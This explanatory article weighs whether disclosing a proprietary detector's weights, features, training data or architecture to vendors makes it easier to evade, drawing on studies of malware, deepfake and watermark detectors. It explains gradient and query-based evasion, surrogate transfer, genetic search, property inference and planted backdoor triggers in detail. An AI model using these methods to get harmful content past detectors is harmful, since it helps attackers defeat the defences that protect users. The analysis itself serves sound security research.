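# Sharing a Proprietary Detection Model with Outside Vendors: Does Disclosing How It Works Make It Easier to Evade?

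## What is shared with a vendor and what the dispute is about

A detector is a model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Security companies run detectors on files to catch malware, banks run them on payments to catch fraud, and online platforms run them on posts and videos to catch phishing, deepfakes and banned content. Owners often bring in other firms to host, test or audit a detector or build it into a product, and each firm learns something about how the detector works. People who build and study detectors disagree about whether that knowledge makes evasion easier, and about how much an owner should worry if it does.

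### The detector and the firms around it

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of attacks on machine learning, uses the example of a detector for malicious software. Software turns each program file into features, a list of numbers *x* that describe the file, such as its size or how often it calls certain system functions. The model is a mathematical function *h*(*x*) whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The owner trains the model by running a learning algorithm on many files already labelled malicious or harmless, which adjusts the weights to bring the function's answers closer to the labels. For a new file, the function returns a score, often the probability that the file is malicious, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches the threshold *t*. The detector's internals are its features, training data, architecture (the form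 of the function), weights and threshold.

A low threshold *t* catches more malware but raises more false alarms. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of deepfake detection, warns that a detector with good test results may be of limited use in practice if its threshold is badly calibrated. The threshold also determines how much an attacker has to lower a file's score, since any score below *t* evades detection even if the file still looks suspicious.

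Some owners sell access to their models to recover part of what they spent on training. Developing a model in-house can easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), so firms without one pay to use somebody else's. Other companies share their scanners to get antivirus results in return. VirusTotal is a website that checks submitted files and web addresses against more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services. In May 2016, it began requiring every scanning company that wanted antivirus results through its programming interface to add its own scanner to the public site (VirusTotal, 2016). New scanners also had to show a certification or an independent review.

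VirusTotal's arrangements with security companies vary. Its *How it works* page explains that, for checks on web addresses, some companies have given VirusTotal their databases to store on its own premises, while others keep the data and answer queries from their own servers. When the security company Cybereason joined in November 2017, VirusTotal (2017) announced that Cybereason's proprietary machine-learning engine would analyse submitted files, that users would see its verdicts, and that SE Labs, an outside testing firm, would review it. Companies also give outsiders access for audits. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) notes that security companies hire outside experts to examine their systems and often promise in advance to publish the report.

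A vendor here is an outside firm that the owner gives access to for any of these purposes. In the Cybereason case, Cybereason is the owner and VirusTotal and SE Labs are vendors, although the antivirus trade commonly calls companies like Cybereason vendors.

### Evasion and the attacker's knowledge

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that it keeps its effect but the detector no longer flags it. For example, attackers cropped, masked or blurred images on real phishing pages to get past a commercial detector. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that researchers found 100 such attempts, none of which needed any mathematics, among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain.

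An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a slight change so that a model misjudges it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system take the wearer for another person. Evasion can also use cruder methods, and an adversarial example can be useless for evasion if the change breaks the content it was meant to get past the model. Unlike a photograph with a few changed pixels, a program with a few changed bytes may no longer work. NIST notes that methods developed for images often produce infeasible examples when researchers apply them to network traffic or program files.

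Attackers differ in what they know about a model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights. A firm that runs a copy of the detector on its own machines has this access. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change lowers the score without sending anything to the live system. Black-box access means no knowledge of the internals and, at most, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) studied black-box access, using deepfake detectors as an ordinary user would, with no view of their parameters, training data or detection logic.

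Sources define these labels differently, which matters when comparing results. NIST calls an attack black-box even if the attacker sees the model's confidence scores, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of the internals, such as the architecture without the weights. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) covers detectors for watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that some AI companies put into generated text. It calls a detector black-box if the detector returns only a yes or no, gray-box if it also returns a measure of statistical confidence, and "no-box" if the attacker cannot query it at all.

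An attacker without the weights can still practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker builds or downloads. For example, a spammer can train a filter on public collections of spam and test messages against it. Transfer occurs when an adversarial example made against one model also works against another, as when a message that gets past the spammer's own filter also gets past the mail provider's. Several research groups have attributed transfer to the tendency of different models trained for the same task to separate harmful from harmless inputs in partly the same way.

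### Five levels of exposure

*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) ranks the ways an owner can expose a detector, drawing on workshops with ten people from news media, technology companies and human rights work. The ranking was designed for deepfake detectors, but little in it is specific to them.

A detector is least exposed when one organisation keeps it for private use, does not disclose that it exists, and never lets outsiders infer its verdicts. This secrecy does not make the detector accurate. In a deepfake detection contest that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, the entry that did best on real users' videos classified about 65% of them correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though nobody had made those videos to defeat it. The entry that ranked first on Facebook's own test videos classified about 83% of those correctly, but only about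 57% of the users' videos. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 survey of deepfake detection still reports that detectors trained on current artifacts may do well in controlled tests and then fail once attackers suppress those artifacts.

Under controlled access, the owner keeps the detector on its own servers and lets approved outsiders send it queries, possibly with a limit on the number. Google's SynthID Detector, which checks content for Google's watermark, began this way. Kohli (2025) announced in *SynthID Detector* that early testers would get it first and that journalists and researchers could join a waiting list, and named the verification firm GetReal Security as a detection partner. The owner can monitor the queries and withdraw access. Leibowicz and colleagues judged that trusted parties can share results in this way without greatly weakening the detector, as long as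 nobody copies the model.

The next option is to publish the model's full design but withhold the weights. Twitter did this when it released its recommendation code in March 2023, although that system ranks posts and does not detect anything. Twitter said it had left out the training data, the weights and any code whose release would weaken its protection against bad actors. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that outsiders therefore could not run the models. In most categories, Twitter also withheld the training code for the classifiers that detect rule-breaking tweets, because it feared that people would use it to game the system.

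With open queries, anyone can submit as many inputs as they like. SynthID Detector has moved to this kind of access since the trial with journalists, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now invites everyone to use it. Leibowicz and colleagues rank open queries as more exposed than a published design, even though the public learns nothing about how the detector works, because a design takes more work to exploit. Without the weights, an attacker needs research skill, data and computing power to train a version, which will fail in slightly different places from the original. With open queries, a patient attacker can find the original's actual mistakes. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 1,000 altered copies of the same video, on average, to beat a detector with 99.9% accuracy. This figure comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance per copy (1/0.001) and assumes that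 the result for each copy is independent. Results for copies of one video are not independent, so the figure illustrates the danger better than it predicts how many tries an attacker would need.

An owner can also reach this level unintentionally. If a platform removes or labels uploads immediately, any user can tell the detector's verdict from what happens to the upload, even though the company has never shared the detector with anyone.

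Publishing a model's weights exposes the most. Anyone can then run the model, inspect it, or train a generator of fake media against it until the fakes pass. People with no technical skill can then use that generator. Some owners accept this exposure. OpenAI, for example, released the moderation model gpt-oss-safeguard together with ROOST, an organisation for open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the model as a core component of OpenAI's own safety systems that everyone may now study.

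Vendor arrangements fit this ranking as follows.

| Arrangement | What the vendor receives | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting on the vendor's machines | The whole trained model | Published weights, for one firm |
| Integration by queries to the owner's servers | Verdicts or scores | Controlled access |
| Integration by a copy inside the vendor's product | The whole trained model, which also goes to every customer | Published weights, for anyone able to take the product apart |
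| Integration that shows verdicts to the public | Verdicts, which it passes on | Open queries |
| Testing | Verdicts on the tester's samples | Controlled access |
| Audit of documents and code | The design, without weights | Untrained design, for one firm |
| Audit of the model itself | The whole trained model | Published weights, for one firm |

The ranking does not separate how much an outsider receives from how many outsiders receive it, because the two go together at its top and bottom. With vendors, they often differ. A hosting firm has everything the public would have after a full release, yet it may be the only firm that does. The risk then depends on whether the firm keeps its copy safe, which the owner cannot easily check. Leibowicz and colleagues prefer query access, which the owner can cut off, to sharing copies of the trained model, because an owner has no way of knowing whether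 someone has compromised the recipient.

### The two claims

The case for caution is that wider access to a detector makes it easier to evade, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues named the detection dilemma. They argue that each use of a detector reveals something about it, making it less likely to work later against skilled opponents, and they add that fraud prevention has often relied on a period of obscurity. However, they recommend a middle course, because they think too little sharing would leave most defenders without the latest methods and discourage research. Many owners still restrict access. Milis and colleagues report that providers of watermarked text keep their detectors private because an attacker could use the answers to guide edits. They add that watermarking researchers had assumed this danger existed, but nobody had measured how much the attacker gains.

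The opposing claim comes from computer security and starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule for military ciphers that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Relying instead on attackers not knowing how a system works is called security through obscurity. Hall and colleagues, who apply the principle to AI, accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, since they must first find out what they are attacking, but object to secrecy as the main protection. They argue that it gives the owner a false sense of security and weakens the system over time, because outsiders who might have found its faults never see it. On this view, a detector that fails as soon as a vendor understands it was already weak, and the owner should fix it instead of keeping its design secret.

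### Evasion among the other risks of sharing

Owners who hesitate to share a model often worry about losses other than evasion. A competitor may copy the model from a leaked file or through model extraction, which means rebuilding all or part of it from its answers to queries. The model may also reveal facts about its private training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of a bank whose shared model lets an outsider infer its borrowers' default rate, which could frighten depositors if it became known. NIST classes both losses as breaches of privacy and evasion as a breach of integrity, because in evasion the attacker wants a wrong output and need not learn anything confidential.

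A contract that forbids a vendor from building a competing product protects the owner's revenue but does little to prevent evasion. Yang and colleagues propose retraining a model so that its users cannot infer the owner's business secrets, which is a different aim from making the model hard to fool. Extraction still matters to the dispute over evasion because a stolen or rebuilt copy makes an excellent surrogate for the original.

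Outsiders can also damage a detector in a way unrelated to disclosure. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025) describes how a third party that supplies training data for a deepfake detector could plant hidden triggers in the data. The finished detector stays accurate on ordinary material but misjudges anything that carries the trigger. This attack creates a new flaw and requires influence over training. A vendor that receives a finished detector and discovers that it misses a certain kind of altered file has found an existing flaw, which an attacker with no inside knowledge might also have found. Hall and colleagues argue more generally that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack that somebody finds.

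Revealing an existing flaw can still do harm. Someone with the weights may find in an afternoon a gap that would take months to find by blind trial, and in those months the owner may retrain the detector and close it. Disclosure makes the search easier for a friendly auditor as well as for an attacker. Hosting is the arrangement in which flaws could be both revealed and added, because a firm that controls the running copy could alter it as well as study it. A tester who sees only verdicts can reveal flaws but cannot add any.

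## What each disclosed part of a detector gives an attacker

An attacker who has a detector's weights can calculate how to evade it. Without the weights, an attacker can practise on a surrogate, which is a model built to behave like the detector. Most of the other internals are useful because they help the attacker build a more accurate surrogate.

### Weights

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, put the attacker's task into a formula:

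*x*′ = arg min *h*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *D*

Here *x*₀ is the original harmful input and *h*(*x*) is the detector's score. The function *d* measures how far an altered input is from the original, and *D* is the largest change the attacker can tolerate, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. The attacker wants *x*′, the input with the lowest score within that limit.

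With the weights, the attacker can calculate the gradient of the score, a list showing how much the score would rise or fall if each feature increased slightly. The attacker changes the input a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this until the score stops falling. In a linear detector, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate it.

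An invented example shows how much work this saves. A logistic detector adds up a file's weighted features to get the log-odds that it is malicious, then converts them to a score between 0 and 1, with log-odds of 0 giving a score of 0.5. A harmful file has log-odds of 3.0, and the detection threshold is a score of 0.5. The attacker can add any of ten harmless features to the file, but no more than two without breaking it. One feature has a weight of −1.3, another has −2.0, and the other eight have 0.

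| Features added | Log-odds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.95 | Flagged |
| The one with weight −1.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | Flagged |
| The one with weight −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Flagged |
| Both | −0.3 | 0.43 | Not flagged |

An attacker who knows the weights can pick the right pair and needs only one submission. Without the weights, an attacker who knows the ten features and learns only whether the file got through has 45 pairs to choose from. Only one pair works, so trying them in random order takes 23 submissions on average ((45 + 1)/2). The saving grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 features there would be 499,500 pairs, and the same search would take about 250,000 submissions on average.

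Real attackers usually have some information that narrows the search. Suppose an attacker learned from the training data that only five of the ten features were common in harmless files, and that the useful pair was among them. Ten pairs would remain, and the average would fall to 5.5 submissions. If the detector also returned its score, the search would be even easier, because the attacker could test the features one at a time.

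Biggio and colleagues tested their method on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords appeared in a file's structure. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files, and assumed that the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might damage the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because for most malicious files, small changes to the keyword counts hardly affected the score, so the gradient could not guide the attack. The attack worked much better when it also tried to make the file resemble known harmless ones. So an attacker with the weights of a complex detector may still need examples of files it accepts.

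Detectors of AI-generated images have proved very sensitive to this kind of attack. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that other researchers had just published, which had an AUC of about 0.95. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Using the detector's weights, Carlini and Farid reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Changing just 1% of the pixels in this way got half of the fakes past the detector. Reducing an ordinary image classifier with the same architecture to chance took a distortion more than 16 times as large.

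Those attacks took less than a tenth of a second per image, but each image needed its own calculation. Carlini and Farid also used the weights to compute changes that work on any fake. A visible patch covering 1% of the picture lowered the AUC to 0.08. A single setting inside the image generator, which made its faces look real to the detector, lowered the AUC to 0.17. Reusable changes are important when an owner shares a detector with a vendor, because one person with the weights could compute a patch and pass it to people who have never seen the detector.

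In more recent tests, attackers with the weights also almost always succeeded. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, ran three attacks on five deepfake detectors, and the strongest succeeded 99.6% of the time when the attacker had the same model and training data as the owner. However, a copy of the weights becomes less useful when the owner retrains the detector. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on a mixture in which a fifth of the images were adversarial examples, then tested them on adversarial examples computed from the original versions. Average success across the three attacks fell from 85.7% to 20.2% when the adversarial training images came from the strongest attack. A former vendor with an outdated copy would be in this position. The test did not cover a vendor with the retrained weights, who could use them to compute new adversarial examples.

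### Threshold

An attacker who can already calculate scores can use the threshold to know when to stop making changes. In the invented detector, adding the feature with weight −2.0 would be enough if the threshold were 0.75, but even the pair would fail if it were 0.4. Carlini and Farid had to choose a threshold for the attack that looks for the smallest possible change, because that attack cannot run without one. They chose one that would wrongly flag 5% of real images, and noted that in practice the choice depends on how many false alarms an owner will accept.

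The threshold is worth less to an attacker than any other part of the detector. An attacker who does not know it can change an input more, so that it scores well below any plausible threshold. Biggio and colleagues consider this the better strategy anyway, because an owner can block inputs that barely pass by adjusting the threshold slightly. The threshold is also the easiest part to replace, although lowering it flags more harmless inputs. An attacker who learns the threshold but cannot calculate, estimate or observe scores gains almost nothing.

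### Features

A detector that works from a list of measured properties reacts only to changes in those properties, so an attacker who has the list knows which changes could affect the result. The most detailed study of how much this helps is now old and concerns a simple system. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for malware. PDFrate ran each file through 1,000 decision trees, which are small models built from yes-or-no questions, and the score was the share of trees that classified the file as malicious.

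PDFrate used 202 features, such as file size and number of fonts, and its developers had described 135 of them in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 and found that they could alter 68 by adding content that PDF readers ignore. They could set 35 of the 68 to almost any value but could only increase the other 33. They then altered 100 malicious files, 97 of which had scored 100% before the changes, and submitted them to the live service.

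Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. The simpler one copied the feature values of a harmless file as closely as possible. The other trained a surrogate model of a different type from PDFrate and used the surrogate's gradient, following the method of Biggio and colleagues. With knowledge of the features alone, the better attack reduced the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. Adding the training data and the exact learning algorithm reduced it to about 28%. The extra knowledge helped the simpler attack more, lowering its median from 42% to 28%. If PDFrate had flagged every file that scored 50% or more, at least three quarters of the altered files would have escaped detection in every test except the simple attack with features alone.

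Šrndić and Laskov concluded that their attacks worked mainly because the attacker knew the features, and that other information was helpful but not crucial. Their evidence is stronger for the second claim. They knew of no way to attack without the features, so they gave the attacker the features in every test. The results therefore show how little the other information added, but not how badly an attacker without the features would have done. This gap is common in malware research. *Android HIV* (2018), a study of Android malware, compared attackers with and without the training data and the ability to query the detector, but all of them knew the features, which the paper describes as the usual starting assumption.

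PDFrate was also an easier target than most. Its owners did not retrain it, and Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that better-known malware detectors had features that were secret or much harder to control. Even with PDFrate, the altered files did not turn out exactly as planned, because changing one feature could change others. For example, adding text to one field also changed the file's size and the relative position of everything in it.

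A list of features is less useful to an attacker who cannot change them. A fraudster who learns that a bank's detector considers the age of an account cannot make a new account older, though they might be able to buy an old one. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) therefore treats the ability to modify features as separate from knowledge of the detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) judged that an attacker could safely change only 17 of the 2,381 features describing a collection of Windows programs. For a collection of Android apps, they assumed that an attacker could add any of 16,978 features. Giving a vendor the full list of features is much riskier in the second case.

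Many image detectors have no hand-written feature list to disclose, because a neural network learns its own features from the pixels. The attacker can already change every pixel. An attacker without the weights of such a detector has to rely on the training data and the architecture.

### Training data

An attacker who trains a surrogate on the owner's data gets a model that makes many of the same mistakes as the detector. In the PDFrate study, having the data lowered the detector's scores only modestly but made the attack much more predictable. When Šrndić and Laskov trained a surrogate with the right algorithm but their own collection of files, it gave their altered files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave the same files 37%. When they used PDFrate's own training data, the surrogate predicted 29% and PDFrate returned 28%. An attacker with the training data could therefore test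 files in private and submit only those likely to pass, leaving the owner with few failed attempts to notice.

The value of this advantage depends on how well an attacker can imitate the training data. Šrndić and Laskov trained a surrogate of a different type from PDFrate on their own files. It did well on similar files but classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number used for the real detectors, and found evasion only slightly less likely than when the attacker had the weights. Withholding the weights therefore gave little protection against an attacker who knew the features and the type of model and had files from the same source as the owner's.

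Owners often cannot keep all of their training data secret. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that an attacker knows 10% of a malware detector's training files, because information about harmless software and well-known malware families is partly public. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* points out that some malware detectors rely on private or scarce examples, which limits the surrogate an attacker can build. An owner loses less by telling a vendor which public collections a detector learned from than by disclosing that it learned from years of the owner's own customers' fraud reports.

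Training data can also reveal which attacks the owner has prepared for. PDFrate's developers proposed adding altered malicious files to the training data to teach the detector to recognise them. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked when the real attack matched the one in the training files. When they used a different attack, the benefit essentially disappeared and detection accuracy fell below 10%. An attacker who could see the altered files would know to try a different attack.

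Knowing where a detector's training data come from is sometimes enough to evade it. Yang, Lie and Papernot consider an owner who retrains on recent files from a platform where anyone can upload. An attacker could add the same small pattern to many harmless programs and upload them. Analysts would correctly label the programs as harmless, and the retrained detector could learn to associate the pattern with harmless programs. The attacker would then add the pattern to malware to help it evade detection. This attack doesn't require a vendor to tamper with anything, but the attacker has to know or guess which platform the owner uses.

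The owner in that study also has a second model, which finds the files least like the training data for analysts to inspect. Yang, Lie and Papernot found that, in some cases, an attack that worked on the malware detector did not work well on this second model. An attacker who knows everything about the main detector may still fail if the owner has not disclosed its other checks.

### Architecture and pretraining

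An early result suggested that an attacker did not need to know a detector's architecture. Carlini and Farid trained their own detector of AI-generated images, which used a smaller network than the target and had about three times its error rate. They computed adversarial examples on this surrogate, without using the target's weights, and these reduced the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. They argued that withholding a detector's details is therefore not a valid defence. They still did not release their attack code, to make misuse slightly harder.

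That experiment involved only one surrogate and one target. Both used networks from the ResNet series, and both were trained on fakes made by the image generator ProGAN. It is impossible to tell from one pair whether transfer would have worked without these similarities.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tried to separate these factors by training 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. A backbone is the main network that processes the image. Three were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring regions, and three were transformers, which compare all parts of the image with one another. Pretraining is what the backbone learns on another task before it learns to detect fakes. Half of the detectors were pretrained on ImageNet,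 a large collection of labelled photographs, and half on face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake (swapped faces, transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth contained all four.

Mamede and colleagues then used two attacks to alter each of 2,000 fake images to fool each of the 60 detectors. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. The other attack, CW-EOT, looks for a change that still works after the image has been slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisier, and it pushes the score some distance past the surrogate's threshold. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Mamede and colleagues tested the resulting 240,000 images on every detector. Each attack therefore had 60 white-box tests and 3,540 tests of transfer from one detector to another (60 × 59). They counted a success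 only when the target had caught the original fake and missed the altered one.

With the target's own weights, AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time and CW-EOT 99.96%. When the attacks used a different detector as a surrogate, their average success rates fell to 7.21% and 19.52%, respectively. An attacker who chose a surrogate at random from this collection would fail on most images. But the averages include many badly matched pairs of surrogate and target, and information about the target would help an attacker avoid them.

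Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared a given characteristic with pairs that did not, while keeping the other characteristics they had measured the same. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
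| Architecture family (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight gains were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. What an owner should protect most depends on the attack. For AutoAttack, the exact backbone was by far the most useful thing to know. For CW-EOT, the more successful attack overall, pretraining and training data were more useful than the backbone. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone may react to small changes in similar ways, while networks that learned from the same images may rely on the same unreliable clues, but they did not examine the networks' internal workings to check this.

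Few owners pretrain a network themselves. Many start from one of a small number of public models, and may name it in a product description or a form for a vendor without regarding it as sensitive. That disclosure could help an attacker choose a surrogate. In the CW-EOT tests, average success was 27% to 33% when surrogate and target had the same pretraining and 6% to 12% when they did not. Withholding the name of the starting model may only delay an attacker, who can build surrogates from each of the popular ones.

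The weights help an attacker far more than any of these details. Even between detectors with the same backbone, AutoAttack's changes transferred only 21% to 32% of the time on average, while an attacker who had the target itself succeeded 99.78% of the time. An auditor who receives a description of the architecture and pretraining therefore gains some ability to evade the detector, but far less than a hosting firm that receives the trained model.

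Serrano and colleagues found much higher transfer rates. Their strongest attack succeeded 89.8% of the time when the surrogate and target had different architectures but the same training data, only about ten points below the white-box result. Their other two attacks succeeded 56.5% and 59.9% of the time. Shared training data probably explains part of the difference between these results and the averages Mamede and colleagues reported, but not all of it. In the Mamede study, CW-EOT changes transferred only 21% to 37% of the time on average, even between detectors with the same training data. The two groups used different detectors and attacks, and Serrano and colleagues allowed slightly larger changes to each pixel. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the detector got the attacked image wrong, which could include images it would have got wrong anyway.

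Serrano and colleagues also report a success rate of 65.1% for the same architecture with different data. This figure does not measure what an attacker loses without the training data, because they trained all the detectors, including the surrogate and the target, on the same collection of videos. The different data were the images they attacked, which came from another collection.

Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker choose which company's detector to attack. In *Nearly Solved?*, a student course paper, Levy and Liebmann (2024) ran the same query attack on two deepfake detectors. It succeeded about 70% of the time against one that judged an image in small patches, and about 30% of the time against one built on CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions. Neither detector was very accurate before the attack, and two examples are too few to show that one type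 is generally safer.

### Using many surrogates at once

An attacker can use more than one surrogate. Mamede and colleagues calculated how often a hypothetical attacker, which they called an oracle, would succeed if it always used the best surrogate for each image. When the oracle could use any of the 59 other detectors and either attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of the images that the target had originally caught, averaged across targets.

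The strict oracle is meant to represent an attacker who cannot copy the target's backbone or obtain its full training data. It excludes any surrogate that has the same backbone or was trained on all the kinds of fake in the target's training set. Its average success rate was still 64.5%. Almost all of this came from CW-EOT, which reached 62.6% on its own, compared with 29.7% for AutoAttack.

The 64.5% figure is an upper bound for this set of surrogates and attacks, not a prediction of a real attacker's success rate. Under the rules, 30 to 40 surrogates remain for each target, each providing two altered versions of every image. In the oracle result, an image counts as a success if any of those 60 to 80 versions evades the target. A real attacker would not know which version works without feedback from the target, and might have to submit dozens of versions of the same picture. An owner who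 limits or monitors queries could make this difficult. An attacker with only one attempt per image would do worse, and one who picked the surrogate at random might do no better than the single-surrogate averages.

The strict oracle also has more information than its name suggests. Its surrogates may share the target's pretraining, which was the most valuable characteristic for CW-EOT. They were trained on the same real photographs, and their fakes may partly overlap with the target's. Its success rate therefore does not show what an attacker with no information could do.

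The fall from 96.4% to 64.5% shows roughly what an owner gains by hiding the backbone and the full training data from an attacker who can use the target's answers, although some of that fall comes from having fewer surrogates to choose from. Mamede and colleagues conclude that secrecy about the model and its data is not enough against such an attacker, and the evidence supports them for these detectors. However, none of the detectors had been hardened against adversarial examples, and most were specialists. The specialists averaged an AUC of 93.1% on the single kind of fake each had trained on, but all 60 detectors averaged only 75.3% on the full mixture. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

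### What a model reveals about its training data

A shared model can reveal general facts about its training data, such as the default rate among a bank's borrowers, even if the owner keeps the data private. In their study of firms that sell access to models, Yang and colleagues explain how an outsider can work out such a figure. The method works because models trained on similar data tend to have similar weights and outputs.

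The outsider first collects data of the same kind as the owner's. For a bank's model, this could be customer records from another bank. The outsider draws many samples, some with a high default rate and some with a low one, and trains a separate model, called a shadow model, on each. Because the outsider knows each sample's default rate, they can train a predictor that estimates the rate from a shadow model's weights. They then apply the predictor to the weights of the bank's model to estimate the bank's own default rate.

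Ateniese and colleagues introduced this attack in 2015 for outsiders who have the weights. According to Yang and colleagues, another group showed in 2021 that queries can be enough. The outsider sends the same inputs to every shadow model and to the owner's model, then compares the answers instead of the weights. Yang and colleagues tested both versions on a model that predicts which bank customers will respond to a marketing call. Their outsider had 500 shadow models, 400 of them approximated rather than fully trained, and tried to tell whether the default rate was above or below 5%. The query version used 1,000 inputs. Offering only query access therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

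The attack becomes less reliable when the outsider's data differ from the owner's. If two banks have very different customers, what the outsider learns from one may not apply to the other. Owners can also weaken the attack by adding random noise to the training data, the training process or the model's answers, but this makes the model less accurate. The owner of a detector would have to accept more missed harmful inputs or more false alarms to protect a business secret.

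The same method might also help with evasion. Detectors often do poorly on kinds of harmful input that were rare or missing in their training data, as the specialists trained by Mamede and colleagues did, so an attacker would like to know which kinds those were. For instance, someone with a copy of a deepfake detector could train some shadow models with edited faces and some without, then try to tell which group the copy resembled. Yang and colleagues tested a marketing model, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a detector. An attacker who can query the detector could more simply submit a few examples of each kind and see which get through.

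## What an attacker can learn without being told

Telling a vendor how a detector works does harm only through details that attackers could not have found out anyway. Measuring that harm means comparing the success rate of an attacker who has the disclosed information with that of an attacker who has only what any user of the service has. The second rate is often high, but it depends on what the detector returns and whether anyone limits or monitors queries.

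### Repeated queries

In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered copy of a harmful input and uses the answer to decide what to submit next. The answer may be a score, a yes-or-no verdict, or only a visible consequence. Leibowicz and colleagues rank the consequences by how much they reveal. Removing or labelling a post immediately gives the strongest signal. A delayed removal gives a weaker one, and a late account penalty that doesn't identify the offending post is weaker still.

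An attacker learns more from scores than from verdicts because scores show progress. If a change lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.85, the detector still flags the file, but the attacker knows the change helped. With verdicts alone, the same attempt looks like a failure. In the invented detector with ten harmless features and one pair that evades, an attacker with verdicts needed 23 submissions on average. An attacker with scores can test each feature alone and then submit the best two together, which takes 11 submissions. With 1,000 features, scores reduce the average from about 250,000 submissions to 1,001. This method works so well only because the invented detector adds up its features. Where features interact, testing them one at a time can mislead the attacker.

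In the crudest query attack, the attacker uses no feedback and submits altered copies until one passes. In the earlier example, each copy had a 0.1% chance of passing, so the attacker needed 1,000 copies on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies passes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Copies submitted | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
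| 500 | 39.4% |
| 693 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95.0% |

A cap of 50 queries per account leaves this attacker a 4.9% chance. With ten accounts, the attacker has 500 queries and a 39.4% chance, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the owner can stop people from opening more accounts.

Copies of one video share most of what the detector reacts to, so their chances of passing are not independent. Suppose one video in ten is easy to disguise, so that each copy of it has a 1% chance of passing, and copies of the other nine never pass. The average chance per copy is still 0.1%, but 1,000 copies of a randomly chosen video now succeed about 10% of the time, instead of the 63% that independence would give. Assuming independence therefore overstates the success of an attacker who alters copies blindly, but it understates the success of one who learns from the detector's responses,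 because later copies have a better chance than earlier ones. The second error matters more in practice, since recent attacks on malware detectors succeed with far fewer than 1,000 queries.

### An early automated search

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, showed how far an attacker could get with a detector's scores and repeated attempts. They attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files, a re-implementation of PDFrate and Hidost, whose developers had designed it to resist evasion. They used genetic search, which imitates natural selection. A program randomly changed a malicious file to produce 48 variants, submitted them to the detector, kept the ones with the best scores and changed those again, for up to 20 generations. It also opened each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and replaced any that no longer did harm.

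The search found working evasive versions of all 500 malicious files in the study, against both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, mostly for sandbox tests. The program also reused changes that had worked on earlier files. A single change was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate.

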